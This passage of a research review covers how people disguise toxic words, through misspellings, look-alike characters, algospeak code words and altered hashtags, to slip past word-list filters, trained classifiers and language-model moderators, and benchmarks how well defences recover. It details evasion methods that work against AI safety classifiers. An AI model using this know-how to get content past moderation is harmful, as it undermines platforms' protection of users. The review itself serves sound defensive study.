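A filter's operator doesn't know in advance what rules attackers will use to alter words. Kurita and colleagues call this a major limitation of training on altered text, since attackers can easily change which words they disguise. They also cite machine translation research in which training on artificial misspellings helped with similar artificial misspellings but not with naturally occurring errors.

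Part of the recovery may also come from the model flagging comments more readily. Each detector scores a comment and flags it if the score passes a threshold, which the researchers set to maximise F1 on the training comments. If the training comments contain disguised insults, the signs of toxicity are weaker and the best threshold may be lower. A lower threshold raises recall even if the model has learned nothing about altered spellings.

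The published scores fit this explanation. The precision figures below were calculated from the reported recall and F1. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, and it does not depend on the threshold.

| Logistic regression on Jigsaw | Original comments | Altered comments | Altered, after training on altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
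| Recall | 0.822 | 0.344 | 0.632 |
| Precision | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| F1 | 0.652 | 0.459 | 0.565 |
| AUC | 0.959 | 0.877 | 0.906 |

For every 1,000 toxic comments, the retrained model caught 288 more but also raised about 450 more false alarms. Retraining restored only 35% of the lost AUC, compared with 60% of the lost recall. On OffensEval, it restored 25% of the lost AUC. So the model learned something about the altered spellings, but less than its recall suggests.

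Adding the same spellings to a word-list filter would probably help less than retraining the model did, because some of the disguises are ordinary words. In one example, the program turned "hell" into "fell", and a list that included "fell" would block messages about falling prices. The retrained model could also give more weight to words the attack hadn't changed, which a list can't do.

Training on altered text can make a detector worse on ordinary text. After such training, BERT's F1 on the original Jigsaw comments fell from 0.685 to 0.653. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports larger losses. Adding one adversarial example for every three ordinary ones lowered accuracy on ordinary Jigsaw comments by 6.1 percentage points for BERT and 10.9 for the related model RoBERTa. On a different dataset, ToxiGen, the same method was the most effective of the defences tested,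 raising accuracy on adversarial text by 45 and 59 points for the two models.

Results in Korean are more encouraging. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) describes a set of rules for altering toxic text and finds that detectors trained on both plain and altered text generally did best. Training on text altered by only two rules also helped a detector handle text altered by more of them. The heavier alterations combined rules from the same set, so this result doesn't show whether the detector would catch unfamiliar disguises.

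### Defences that look for the original word

A filter can recover the original word instead of storing every altered spelling. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano used a filter to correct comments before Perspective scored them. The filter searches each comment for approximate matches to a list of toxic words, allowing for look-alike characters, repeated letters and inserted punctuation or spaces. It replaces each match with the normal spelling.

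The test of the filter used 24 toxic comments from Perspective's website, with 1,000 lightly altered and 1,000 heavily altered variants of each. Without the filter, the average toxicity score fell to about 50% or less for 18 of the comments with light alteration and 22 with heavy alteration. With the filter, the average came within three percentage points of the original score for all but three comments with light alteration and all but four with heavy alteration. The largest shortfall was 26 points. The filter roughly doubled processing time.

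This is a much better recovery than Kurita and colleagues achieved, but the filter had an easier task. It still needed a list of target words. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano built that list by running every word of the same 24 comments through Perspective and keeping those that scored above 50%, so only 23 entries covered the test almost perfectly. The filter could not have corrected a disguised insult missing from the list. All 24 comments were toxic, so the test also couldn't measure how often the filter would "correct" a harmless word into an insult.

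Normalisation can undo some of these alterations without a list of toxic words. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, added a normalising step to a Polish safety classifier. The step replaces look-alike characters and digits with ordinary letters, closes up spaced-out words and shortens repeated letters, but leaves web addresses and genuine numbers unchanged. They tested it on 520 harmful Polish prompts with six kinds of alteration. The average F1 over five categories of harm was 0.496 on the original prompts.

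| Alteration | F1 without normalisation | F1 with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 0.477 | 0.496 |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 |

Normalisation recovered about three-quarters of the average loss and needed no new training. The researchers chose not to restore missing accents, so it did not help with that change. It recovered only about half of the loss from the heavy combination, which is probably the hardest case to undo step by step.

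Górski and colleagues call the test a "partly closed loop" because they wrote both the alterations and the rules that reverse them. They don't treat it as evidence about an attacker who adapts. The test also can't measure false alarms, because every prompt in the set was harmful.

Kurita and colleagues used a denoising autoencoder instead of hand-written rules, training the network to restore altered words from context. Unlike a detector trained on altered comments, it doesn't depend on the attacker's list, because its training text contained alterations to all kinds of words. The researchers still had to guess which kinds of alteration attackers would use, but they argue that only a limited range of changes leaves a word readable.

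A detector built on this network had a recall of 0.642 on Jigsaw against altered spellings alone, compared with 0.608 for BERT. BERT had higher recall against filler alone, at 0.882 compared with 0.810. The two were almost equal against the full attack, at 0.597 for the detector and 0.604 for BERT. Neither model was trained on comments altered with the attacker's list.

Since the two detectors had different weaknesses, Kurita and colleagues averaged their scores. On the full attack, this ensemble had a recall of 0.725, catching 121 more of every 1,000 toxic comments than BERT did. Its F1 was slightly lower than BERT's, which implies that it also wrongly flagged about 310 more harmless comments for every 1,000 toxic ones.

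The ensemble's advantage was clearer after both detectors had trained on altered comments. Its recall rose to 0.799, compared with 0.765 for BERT, so it caught 34 more toxic comments per 1,000, with only about 20 more false alarms. This was the best result against the full attack on Jigsaw, but the ensemble still missed a fifth of the toxic comments.

### Scoring characters instead of words

A detector can also learn from short strings of characters instead of looking for the original word, because some of those strings stay the same when the spelling changes. One matching string is weak evidence, but a classifier can combine many of them across a comment.

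In *Do Characters Abuse More Than Words?*, Mehdad and Tetreault (2016) used nearly a million user comments to compare two classifiers of the same kind, one trained on sequences of one to five words and the other on strings of one to five characters.

| Features | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 60% | 84% | 70% |
| Characters | 72% | 83% | 77% |

Recall rose by 12 percentage points while precision fell by only one. When Sood and colleagues switched to a longer word list on their news site, recall rose by 17 points but precision fell by eight. The sites and definitions differ, so this is only a loose comparison, but it suggests that changing what a detector checks can raise recall with less loss of precision than adding words.

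Nobody had altered these comments for the experiment, so the gain includes every advantage of using characters, such as matching related forms of a word. The researchers read the comments on which the two classifiers disagreed and found that using characters helped most with disguised or irregular spellings, including mixtures of letters and digits. They expected a smaller difference on sites with little moderation, where people have less reason to disguise words. Neither classifier reliably caught abuse that depended on a rare word.

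Serrà, Leontiadis and colleagues (2017) addressed those rare and new words in *Class-based Prediction Errors to Detect Hate Speech with Out-of-vocabulary Words*. They trained a separate model for each class of text, such as abusive and harmless, to predict each character from the ones before it. Each model's errors on a new message measure how unexpected the text is for that class. If the model trained on abuse predicts the message better than the one trained on harmless text, the message is more likely to be abusive. Another network then uses these errors to classify the message.

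This method needs only a word's characters and their order, so it can score a word that appears on no list and in no training comment. Serrà and colleagues tested it on abusive tweets, split so that the test tweets contained out-of-vocabulary words. It beat competing methods by 4% to 11% in what they describe as preliminary studies.

This method should work well on altered spellings, which keep much of the original word, and on new insults built from familiar parts. With "thot" or "salads", the models would have to rely on the surrounding text.

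## Observation of how people disguise and replace words

In most experiments with altered words, researchers wrote the rules for altering them. Kurita and colleagues, for example, used a program that shuffled letters and swapped in look-alike characters. Such tests are a poor guide to everyday filtering unless people disguise words in similar ways. Other researchers have therefore collected altered spellings from real posts, or studied communities whose members were writing under a filter or a ban.

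### Altered spellings collected from real text

Le and colleagues extracted more than 600,000 altered spellings from 18.3 million texts. The texts came from nine collections, including tweets, Wikipedia comments, Reddit posts, news comments and search queries. They chose these collections because they contained abuse and so were likely to contain disguised words.

A word list would need fewer entries than that total suggests. The total includes different capitalisations, such as "democrats" and "democRATs", as separate spellings, but a filter that converts text to lower case treats them as one. The collection also includes altered forms of harmless words, such as "Hi-Larious" for "hilarious", because most of the texts were not abusive.

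The researchers looked for altered spellings with their extended version of Soundex, which groups tokens by sound code and then checks their edit distance. For example, "republicans", "repubLIEcans" and "republic@@ns" all have the code RE4425. A search for variants of "republicans" finds "repubLIEcans" with a limit of one edit, and also finds "republic@@ns" with a limit of two.

The method doesn't rely on guesses about how people will alter a word, so it can find spellings that no rule would have produced. But Ye, Le and Lee (2023) point out in *NoisyHate* that the method treats "maim" and "mam" as variants of each other.

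Le and colleagues compared their collection with three earlier programs that alter words by rule. TextBugger imitates typing errors and simple look-alikes, VIPER adds accents, and DeepWordBug substitutes look-alike characters from other alphabets. They generated every variant each program could produce for a set of offensive words, then checked how many of those variants people had actually written. On Reddit, they used five common words and counted a spelling only if at least 50 different people had used it. They also searched 34 million news comments for variants of more than 3,000 words.

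| Source of the spellings | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 126 of 244 (51.6%) | 11,000 of 152,000 (7.1%) |
| VIPER | 1 of 31 (3.2%) | 25 of 19,000 (0.1%) |
| DeepWordBug | 0 of 31 (0%) | 51 of 19,000 (0.3%) |
| Collected from real text | 266 of 323 (82.4%) | 16,000 of 29,000 (55.7%) |

A list of all of TextBugger's spellings would have about 14 entries for each one that appeared in the news comments, while a list of the collected spellings would have fewer than two. Unused entries do little harm if they are nonsense strings, but some of TextBugger's are ordinary words, such as "dub" for "dumb" and "garage" for "garbage".

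About 44% of the spellings in the collected list did not occur anywhere in the 34 million news comments. Some may be unrelated words that the method grouped by mistake, and others may be spellings that people used only once or twice on another site. The percentages count each spelling once, however often people used it, so they don't measure how many toxic messages a filter would miss without the collected spellings.

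### Recovering the original words

Software that could restore the original spelling would make most of these entries unnecessary. Ye and colleagues tested this with toxic comments from a Jigsaw collection of about two million comments. To create the test sentences, they used a BERT model to find the word that contributed most to each comment's toxicity score, then replaced it with an altered spelling that people had used online. They kept the 1,339 sentences whose alterations Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged realistic after comparing them with the originals.

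The researchers ran the altered sentences through four spelling correctors and measured how often each one restored the original word:

| Corrector | Repeated letters | Missing letters | Symbols or digits | Changed capitals | Capitals that spell a new word | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search suggestions | 70% | 75% | 32% | 93% | 95% | 76% |
| pyspellchecker | 54% | 48% | 81% | 95% | 95% | 73% |
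| Bing Spell Check | 41% | 53% | 43% | 94% | 96% | 63% |
| NeuSpell | 29% | 55% | 45% | 87% | 93% | 58% |

The overall figures overstate how much the correctors would help a filter, because they include words with altered capitals, such as "sTuPId", which a filter can catch by ignoring case. Averaged over the three other kinds of alteration, the correctors restored between 43% and 61% of the words. No corrector was best at all three. Google's suggestions did best on repeated and missing letters, while pyspellchecker, which compares each word with a dictionary by edit distance, did best on symbols and digits. Ye and colleagues suggest that pyspellchecker did well overall because it always returns its best guess, even when the others would leave a word unchanged. On a forum full of names and slang, this could turn harmless words into ones on the filter's list.

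They also tested moderation models on the original and altered sentences. All the sentences were toxic, so a model's recall is the share it flagged. Perspective's recall fell from 81% to 67% when one word in each sentence changed. A RoBERTa model trained on tweets had the highest recall on the originals, at 92%, but lost at least 35 percentage points on the altered sentences, where no model except Perspective exceeded 56%. RoBERTa distinguishes capitals from lowercase letters, which probably made it more vulnerable to spellings such as "sTuPId".

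The researchers altered the most important word in every sentence and deliberately included more of the rarer kinds of alteration, so these losses don't measure how much abuse escapes detection on a real site.

### A dictionary that grows with use

A list of altered spellings goes out of date as people invent new ones. *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built to keep up with them. Its database held more than two million tokens, grouped under more than 400,000 sound codes, and a program regularly added new tokens from recent tweets. By comparison, the longest of the published lists of toxic words has about 11,000 entries.

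The comparison is loose because CRYPTEXT's two million tokens include correctly spelled and harmless words, and nobody has marked which are toxic. A filter would use CRYPTEXT to normalise text before checking it against an ordinary blocklist, which the operator still has to supply. For each unfamiliar token, CRYPTEXT finds English words that match by sound and spelling, then uses BERT or a similar model to choose the one that best fits the sentence.

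Le and colleagues show that adding altered spellings to a Twitter search can raise the share of negative tweets it returns. In November 2021, 67% of the results for "democrats" were negative, and adding altered spellings of the word raised the share to 87%. For "vaccine", it rose from 46% to 61%. A moderator searching only for the standard spelling would have missed a particularly hostile set of posts, though a negative tweet about a party or a vaccine is not necessarily abusive. Le and colleagues do not report how many more toxic messages a filter catches with CRYPTEXT than without it.

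They also found that Perspective's accuracy dropped by nearly 10% when they replaced a quarter of the words in a text with spellings from the database. That result shows a need for something like CRYPTEXT, but not whether CRYPTEXT meets it.

The earlier work on the 600,000 spellings comes closest to a direct test. Le and colleagues collected altered spellings from a separate set of 34 million news comments and used them to retrain BERT. They measured how often a program could make a toxic message pass as harmless by inserting real altered spellings. Before retraining, the program succeeded with 71% to 82% of the messages BERT had caught, depending on the collection. After retraining, it succeeded with 30% to 41%. The training and test spellings came from different texts, so BERT had not simply memorised the test.

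The protection was much weaker when the program could also use TextBugger's invented misspellings. On the two collections with clear before-and-after figures, the program's success rate fell only from 82% to 72% and from 88% to 67%. So a large collection of real spellings can improve a trained model, but mostly against alterations of the same kind. The test used only toxic messages, so it can't show whether the retrained model flagged more harmless ones. It also doesn't show that a word-list filter would gain as much, because BERT, unlike a word list, can apply what it learned from one altered word to another.

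### A Portuguese sports forum with a filter

The altered spellings in these collections came from many sites with different rules, so they reveal little about how people respond to a particular filter. Laboreiro (2018), in *Noise reduction and normalization of microblogging messages*, examined in detail SAPO Desporto, a Portuguese sports news site that rejected any reader's comment containing an entry on its word list. Of the list's 252 entries, 71 were altered spellings that the operators had added, such as versions with "k" for "c" or "@" for "a".

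Laboreiro and a colleague drew 2,500 comments at random from about 771,000 posted between April 2011 and February 2013, and annotators marked every swear word by hand. They found swearing in 560 comments, or 22%. Of the 783 swear words they marked, 544 (69%) had an altered spelling.

The list contained only 31 of the 109 different swear words in the sample, but it included six of the ten most common. Those six accounted for 382 of the 783 uses. Only 22 uses matched an entry exactly, and Laboreiro thinks that people posted those comments before the operators added the entries. A filter that could recognise every disguise of those six words would have caught nearly half the swearing in the sample without any new entries.

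The sample contained 544 disguised uses, with 289 different altered spellings. Adding the ten most common spellings, such as "kornudo" for "cornudo" (a cuckold), to the list would have matched 161 of those uses, or 30%. The other 279 spellings appeared only 1.4 times each on average. Adding them would have been slow work for few extra matches per entry, and many would never have appeared again.

Normalisation would have suited these rarer spellings much better. Inserting punctuation into words produced 40 spellings, each used once, and a single rule that deletes punctuation inside words would have covered them all. Repeated letters alone produced another 38 spellings with 83 uses, and inserted spaces produced 19 with 21 uses. Three rules could in principle have undone 144 disguised uses that would otherwise have needed 97 list entries, although the rule for spaces would risk joining harmless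 words.

Laboreiro concludes that the filter had little or no significant effect on people's vocabulary, since many kept using the listed words in disguise. The study can't establish this because it has no comparable figures from before the filter and samples only comments that the site published. If the filter rejected most comments with plainly spelled swear words, most of the swearing in the published comments would be disguised even if nobody had changed their habits.

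More popular swear words usually had more spellings, about one for every two uses. Five words had far fewer spellings than their popularity would predict, and four of them were missing from the filter's list. We would expect this if people invented disguises mainly for words that the filter blocked.

People also altered words that the filter allowed. The list omitted "cu" (arse), but the sample contains 31 uses of it with an unnecessary accent. Some of these may be mistakes, because Laboreiro counted every departure from the standard spelling as a disguise. Others may come from people who didn't know which words the filter blocked. Disguise is also common without a filter. Sood and colleagues found that 76% of the top profane words on a news site were misspelled. Laboreiro, who cites this finding, identifies the site as Yahoo! Buzz and says it had no filter at the time. People alter swear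 words for emphasis, as a joke, to show that they belong to a group, or to soften the offence.

The forum therefore offers good evidence that the list failed to stop disguised swearing, and moderate evidence that it encouraged some of it.

### Hashtags after Instagram's ban

In 2012, Instagram banned some hashtags (labels that let other users find a post) that promoted eating disorders, which makes a before-and-after comparison possible. Chancellor and colleagues later gathered posts from January 2011 to November 2014 and identified 672 altered spellings of 17 restricted tags. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) analysed the 2.4 million posts that contained at least one of the original tags or altered spellings.

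After the ban, the share of Instagram posts with an altered tag rose by 13 percentage points. The share did not change significantly in a comparison set of 4,043 tweets that used the same tags, which Twitter had not restricted. Over the whole period, 52% of the Instagram posts contained an altered tag, compared with 15% of the tweets.

This is the strongest evidence in these studies that a ban caused people to change their spelling, because a general fashion for unusual spellings should have affected both sites. The before-and-after difference is more convincing than the gap between 52% and 15%, which partly reflects how the researchers found the posts. They couldn't search Instagram directly for many of the banned tags, so they started from tags that were still searchable, which may have brought in more posts with altered tags.

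The 52% also includes words that nobody would call disguised. Among the most common "variants" one edit away from a restricted tag were "bulimic" and "eatingdisorders", which are ordinary English apart from the missing space. The number of edits gives a better idea of how far people moved from the original tags:

| Edits from the original tag | Different variants | Instagram posts with at least one |
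|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 221 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 108 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4% |

Variants three or four edits away became much more common over time. On Twitter, only 23 of the 608 tweets with an altered tag included a tag more than one edit from the original. An edit-distance check with a limit of one or two would have caught nearly all the altered tags on Twitter but missed many on Instagram, where people had a reason to alter tags more heavily.

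Stewart and colleagues found that individual users became less likely to use altered tags the longer they posted. The overall increase came from newcomers, who arrived with more extreme spellings than established members used, rather than from users learning over time to evade the ban. Newcomers may have wanted to prove that they belonged, or some may have been old members whose accounts Instagram had closed and who returned under new names with safer spellings. The researchers could not distinguish these explanations because they had no record of when each person joined Instagram.

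A hashtag works only if other people search for the same spelling, so a community has to settle on some shared variants. The 672 variants appeared in more than a million posts. On the Portuguese forum, each commenter could invent a new disguise for a swear word, because readers only had to understand it once. A list of altered spellings should therefore catch more when people use the words to find each other than when they use them to swear.

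### Code words and company names

TikTok users often replace words they expect the platform to suppress, a practice known as algospeak. *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, describes a creator who began writing "seggs" for "sex" after TikTok flagged her videos about health. The standard Soundex rules, which encode words by sound, give "seggs" and "sex" the same code, S200, but "seek" and "six" also get that code. A filter that matched these codes alone would catch "seggs" but also block "seek" and "six".

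The article also quotes Daniel Klug, who co-wrote one of the first academic studies of algospeak. The researchers searched TikTok in June 2022 for 70 known code words, contacted 198 creators who had used them, and interviewed 19. The creators said they used code words to avoid unfair restrictions while making sure their intended audience could still find the videos. They often relied on their own theories about what TikTok's software would flag.

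Those 19 interviews explain people's motives but can't show how common code words are, because the researchers chose people who already used them. They also can't show that TikTok would have suppressed the original words. The University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), an interview about another study of the practice, notes that there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation. Many of the examples in that study came from Black, transgender and queer creators, who have been among the most vocal in complaining of suppression. People who believe that a platform blocks a word may replace it even if they are wrong. A filter can therefore change how people write about subjects that its operator never meant to restrict.

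TikTok searches for three of the 70 code words returned no videos, only a reminder of the platform's rules or the number of a crisis line. TikTok had therefore put at least those three on some list of restricted searches. It may still have allowed them in videos, because a platform can restrict searches and posts separately.

"Seggs" sounds like "sex", the word it replaces, unlike the company names that 4chan users substituted for ethnic slurs in 2016. Ali and colleagues describe that substitution as an organised campaign, so people clearly chose the words deliberately. But their description doesn't show how many people took part or how much abuse got past a filter as a result.

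### How long a new entry stays useful

The value of a new list entry depends on how quickly people abandon the word after the filter starts to block it. Suppose an entry matches 100 messages in its first week. It will catch about 1,000 messages in all if matches then fall by a tenth each week, but only about 200 if they halve each week. An operator could measure this decline by recording weekly matches for every new entry, but none of the studies described here did so.

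Klug's account suggests that some word-list entries quickly become less useful. He says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok soon recognises a new spelling and people then switch to another. He gives no figures, and a few disguises on the Portuguese forum remained much more popular than the rest, which suggests that not everyone switches at the same speed.

There is a little evidence on how long a disguise keeps working against a trained system. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues lowered Perspective's score for one comment from 84% to 20% by writing "idiiot", and for another from 80% to 13% by writing "mo.ron". Ye and colleagues entered the same disguised comments in 2022 and got scores of 88% and 86%. A third disguise, "bullshkt", scored 7% in a 2019 experiment and 55% in the 2022 test. At least for altered spellings, these results conflict with the later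 claim in *Not-in-Perspective* that the service had not improved significantly since 2017. But Perspective's developers could have trained the service on the published examples, and it still missed about a third of the altered sentences in NoisyHate.

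## Tests of current moderation services and language models

Online platforms are turning to large language models for moderation, according to *Policy Over Purpose*. These models have been trained on far more text than any list compiler could read, so they may already have learned recent slang. They can also use the rest of a message to interpret a word. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the better models recognised most established slang without a list, but they did worse on improvised code words and on some disguised words in Chinese and Korean.

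### New insults in Chinese

In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested moderation systems on Chinese terms that look harmless but have acquired a toxic meaning. For example, some Chinese internet users call people they consider low-class "Android", as opposed to "Apple" people. "Big smarty" mocks someone who wrongly thinks they are clever.

The researchers took candidate terms from online meme encyclopedias, existing collections of toxic Chinese text, and comments about contentious topics on the social network Weibo. They searched Google for each candidate, gave the top nine results to the large language model Qwen3-Max, and kept the term if the model found a toxic meaning in them. Four people then reviewed the list in two rounds, with a different person checking each term in the second round, which left 974 terms.

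Qwen3-Max also wrote an example sentence for each term, under instructions to convey the toxic meaning through that term alone, without other insults or a hostile tone. Real abuse often contains other clues, so these sentences are probably harder to detect than most abuse a moderator sees.

The table shows the share of 490 toxic sentences that each system flagged. The last two columns split the sentences by whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, could explain the term's toxic meaning beforehand.

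| System | All toxic sentences | Terms the small model knew | Terms it did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu moderation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perspective | 5.9% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Tencent moderation | 16.5% | 16.9% | 16.1% |
| Aliyun, user-content service | 26.3% | 29.1% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 56.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 62.1% | 71.3% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.8% | 90.2% | 81.3% |
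| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8% | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained without search | 87.6% | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to search the web | 92.9% | 91.7% | 94.1% |

The moderation services did far worse than the language models, but new vocabulary is only part of the reason. Baidu's service also missed every hateful sentence in a second test that used ordinary wording, so its score of zero is little evidence of how new terms affect it. Perspective had particular trouble with new terms. Judging by its published scores, it caught about 43% of the ordinary hateful sentences but only 5.9% of those with new terms. Tencent caught about 39% and 16.5%, respectively.

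Perspective also did worse because its definition of "toxic" is narrower than the test's. The 974 terms include euphemisms for sex, infidelity and crime, and veiled political references such as "failed art student" for Hitler. Perspective scores text for rudeness and disrespect, so a polite sentence about an affair is not toxic by its definition.

The more recent language models generally did better. Cui and colleagues attribute this to more recent training text, but newer models are also more capable in general, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. Gemini 3 Flash recognised more than nine in ten of these sentences without a word list or a web search.

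### A word list as training material

Cui and colleagues trained the small model on 484 toxic sentences from their list, 511 harmless sentences containing harmless new terms, and 600 ordinary sentences, half of them toxic. Each toxic sentence came with an explanation that Qwen3-Max wrote from search results.

The 484 training sentences and 490 toxic test sentences add up to 974, the number of terms on the list. Each term had only one example sentence, so the researchers almost certainly used every term once, for either training or testing. They don't say so explicitly, but if the two sets overlapped, some terms would have gone unused and the total would match the number of terms only by coincidence.

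The small model, trained on 484 terms and unable to search, caught 87.6% of the test sentences. It had caught 62.1% before training, about 125 fewer sentences. If the test terms were separate from the training terms, a word-list filter containing those 484 terms would have caught almost none of the test sentences. In that case, training on a curated list can help a model recognise words that are not on it.

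It is less clear what the model learned. It may have learned to flag everyday nouns used as labels for people. It may also have learned what the researchers counted as toxic, or the style of Qwen3-Max, which wrote the toxic sentences in both sets. Cui and colleagues found that the model without search often gave the right answer with a wrong explanation. For example, one term that literally means "deep well ice" sounds like the Chinese for "mentally ill". The model flagged the sentence but explained the term as meaning "emotionally cold".

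The model's accuracy on ordinary text was 93.2% both before training and after training with search.

### Web search instead of list updates

Web search raised the trained model's detection from 87.6% to 92.9%. Nearly all the gain came from terms the small model had not learned, where detection rose by about nine percentage points, compared with one point for terms it had learned. For example, "spring mountain philosophy" became an insult after a televised gala in February 2024, four months after the small model's training data ended. The original model gave a false, harmless meaning for the phrase without search, while the trained model found the real meaning with search.

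The model determines when to look up a word, so nobody has to add the word to a list. But someone still has to explain the word online, so the operator in effect relies on the volunteers who write meme encyclopedias to keep up with slang.

The test was bound to favour searching, because Cui and colleagues kept only terms whose toxic meaning appeared on the first page of Google results. A search would not explain an insult that players on one game server invented last week. The model also has to identify the right word to look up. Its search phrase contained the toxic term in 91% of cases and matched it exactly in 75%.

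The small model's lead over Gemini 3 Flash is too narrow to show that it is better. It caught 455 of the 490 toxic sentences, and Gemini caught 450. The published accuracy implies that the small model wrongly flagged two of the 134 harmless sentences and Gemini four. The researchers also turned off web search for Gemini and the other rival models, which might have done better with it. The result does show that a model small enough for many operators to run themselves can match a much larger one on this task.

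### Improvised code words

Most of the terms in the Chinese test were old enough for a recent model to have learned them. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) instead tested substitutions that a researcher made for the experiment. They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long, and had GPT-4o identify the six words in each that most influenced its verdict. The researcher then changed one to five of those words in seven ways, including misspelling, paraphrase, emoji and code words. Seven language models judged whether each of the resulting 700 versions contained misinformation.

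An average of 2.7 code words was enough to get half the statements past GPT-4o-mini, and with four code words, about 80% passed. Detection fell significantly in all seven models as the number of code words rose. When the researcher misspelled words instead, GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the statements with five altered words. An exact-match word list would miss both code words and unlisted misspellings, so GPT-4o-mini was much less vulnerable than a list to misspellings but still vulnerable to code words.

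Code words also made the statements harder to understand. GPT-4o-mini worked out the original word in only about 40% of cases when a sentence contained a single code word. Fillies and colleagues argue that this limits how useful the tactic is, because a message that nobody understands can't reach an audience. But they measured understanding with language models, and people who already share a code, such as the Instagram users who settled on common variants of banned hashtags, would do better.

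The figure of 2.7 words probably doesn't apply to insults. A false claim about masks depends on several words, and replacing four words out of twelve may leave no recognisable claim. An insult often depends on one word, so a single substitution could hide it. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at guessing an improvised meaning from context.

Together, the two studies suggest that whether a language model recognizes a disguised insult depends more on the word's previous use as an insult than on whether the word looks harmless. "Android" as an insult has appeared in thousands of posts and in published explanations, so a model can learn it or look it up. A substitution that someone made up today has no such record. Word lists also miss new substitutions, but a moderator who notices one can add it to a list in seconds. Retraining a model takes much longer, although an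 operator can also add the new word to a language model's instructions.

### Altered spellings in Korean and Chinese

English misspellings caused GPT-4o-mini little trouble, but Korean and Chinese writers have more ways to change how a word looks while keeping it readable. Korean groups letters into syllable blocks, and a writer can change a single letter within a block. Many Chinese characters are made of parts that are themselves characters, and many different characters sound alike.

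*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* introduces KOTOX, a collection based on 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. Specialists in Korean studied disguised text in online reviews and wrote rules that imitate it. The rules replace letters with ones that sound or look similar, switch to a foreign script, reorder syllables or insert symbols. A program made three altered versions of each pair, using two, three or four kinds of change.

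The researchers trained XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, on the plain sentences. Its F1 was 95.1 on plain test sentences but 53.7 on altered ones, close to the score of about 50 expected from random guessing. When trained on altered sentences instead, it scored 89.6 on altered text and 96.3 on plain text. Similar training had made BERT slightly worse at ordinary English, but it did not make XLM-R worse at plain Korean. Small models trained this way matched or came close to GPT-4.1, which had only five examples in its prompt. The small models also had the advantage of training on sentences altered by the same rules as the test sentences.

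In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 500 real comments from the Chinese social network RedNote, rather than on text disguised by artificial rules. In each comment, the writer had replaced at least one word with something that sounds similar. Half the comments were offensive, and the rest contained jokes or typing errors. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest F1, 0.672. It caught 54% of the offensive comments, and 88% of the comments it flagged were offensive. GPT-4o caught only 44%, but 95% of the comments it flagged were offensive.

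The models had the most trouble when the replacement was also an ordinary Chinese character. One comment literally says that a building is sheltered from the wind, but it sounds like a sentence calling someone an idiot who has gone crazy. These are the F1 scores for Qwen2.5-72B, which caught more offensive comments than any other model:

| What replaced the original characters | Comments | F1 |
|---|---|---|
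| Other Chinese characters | 352 | 0.57 |
| Latin letters | 87 | 0.89 |
| Digits | 32 | 0.74 |
| A mixture | 29 | 0.88 |

A disguised word is hard to detect when the sentence still makes sense, as with the sentence about a sheltered building or the English stand-in "ducking". A row of Latin letters in a Chinese sentence is easier to detect because it obviously shows that something is missing. The scores for digits and mixtures are less reliable because they come from few comments.

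Asking the models to reason step by step made them miss more offensive comments. GPT-4o's recall fell from 44% to 37%, and in the building example it explained why a sentence about wind was harmless. Giving the models the pronunciation worked better. Guo and colleagues converted each comment to pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, and added it to the prompt. GPT-4o then caught 16 more of the 250 offensive comments and wrongly flagged three more harmless ones. Qwen2.5-32B caught 14 more, with two more false alarms. Adding pinyin is a form of normalisation that leaves the choice between the two readings to the model. A filter that matched pinyin against a word list would flag every literal mention of a sheltered building.

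### Newer models on altered Chinese characters

The most recent of these tests, *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 12 models from 2025 and 2026. It uses 980 Chinese texts, about two-thirds of them harmful, with characters altered in two ways. One splits a character into its parts, and the other replaces some parts with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. Two readers who saw the altered characters one at a time, without context, correctly identified 99% of them.

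The researchers altered the words that made a text harmful, the surrounding words, or both. On average across these conditions, the share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points. It rose by 12.5 points when the researchers altered both kinds of words. The models also sometimes treated harmless text as harmful when its characters looked odd, and false alarms rose by 4.7 points on average.

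The loss varied greatly between models. The table shows what share of each model's correct answers on the original texts stayed correct after both kinds of words were altered. It covers a subset of 157 texts.

| Model | Characters split into parts | Symbols from other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% | 67% |
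| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 63% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 52% | 43% |

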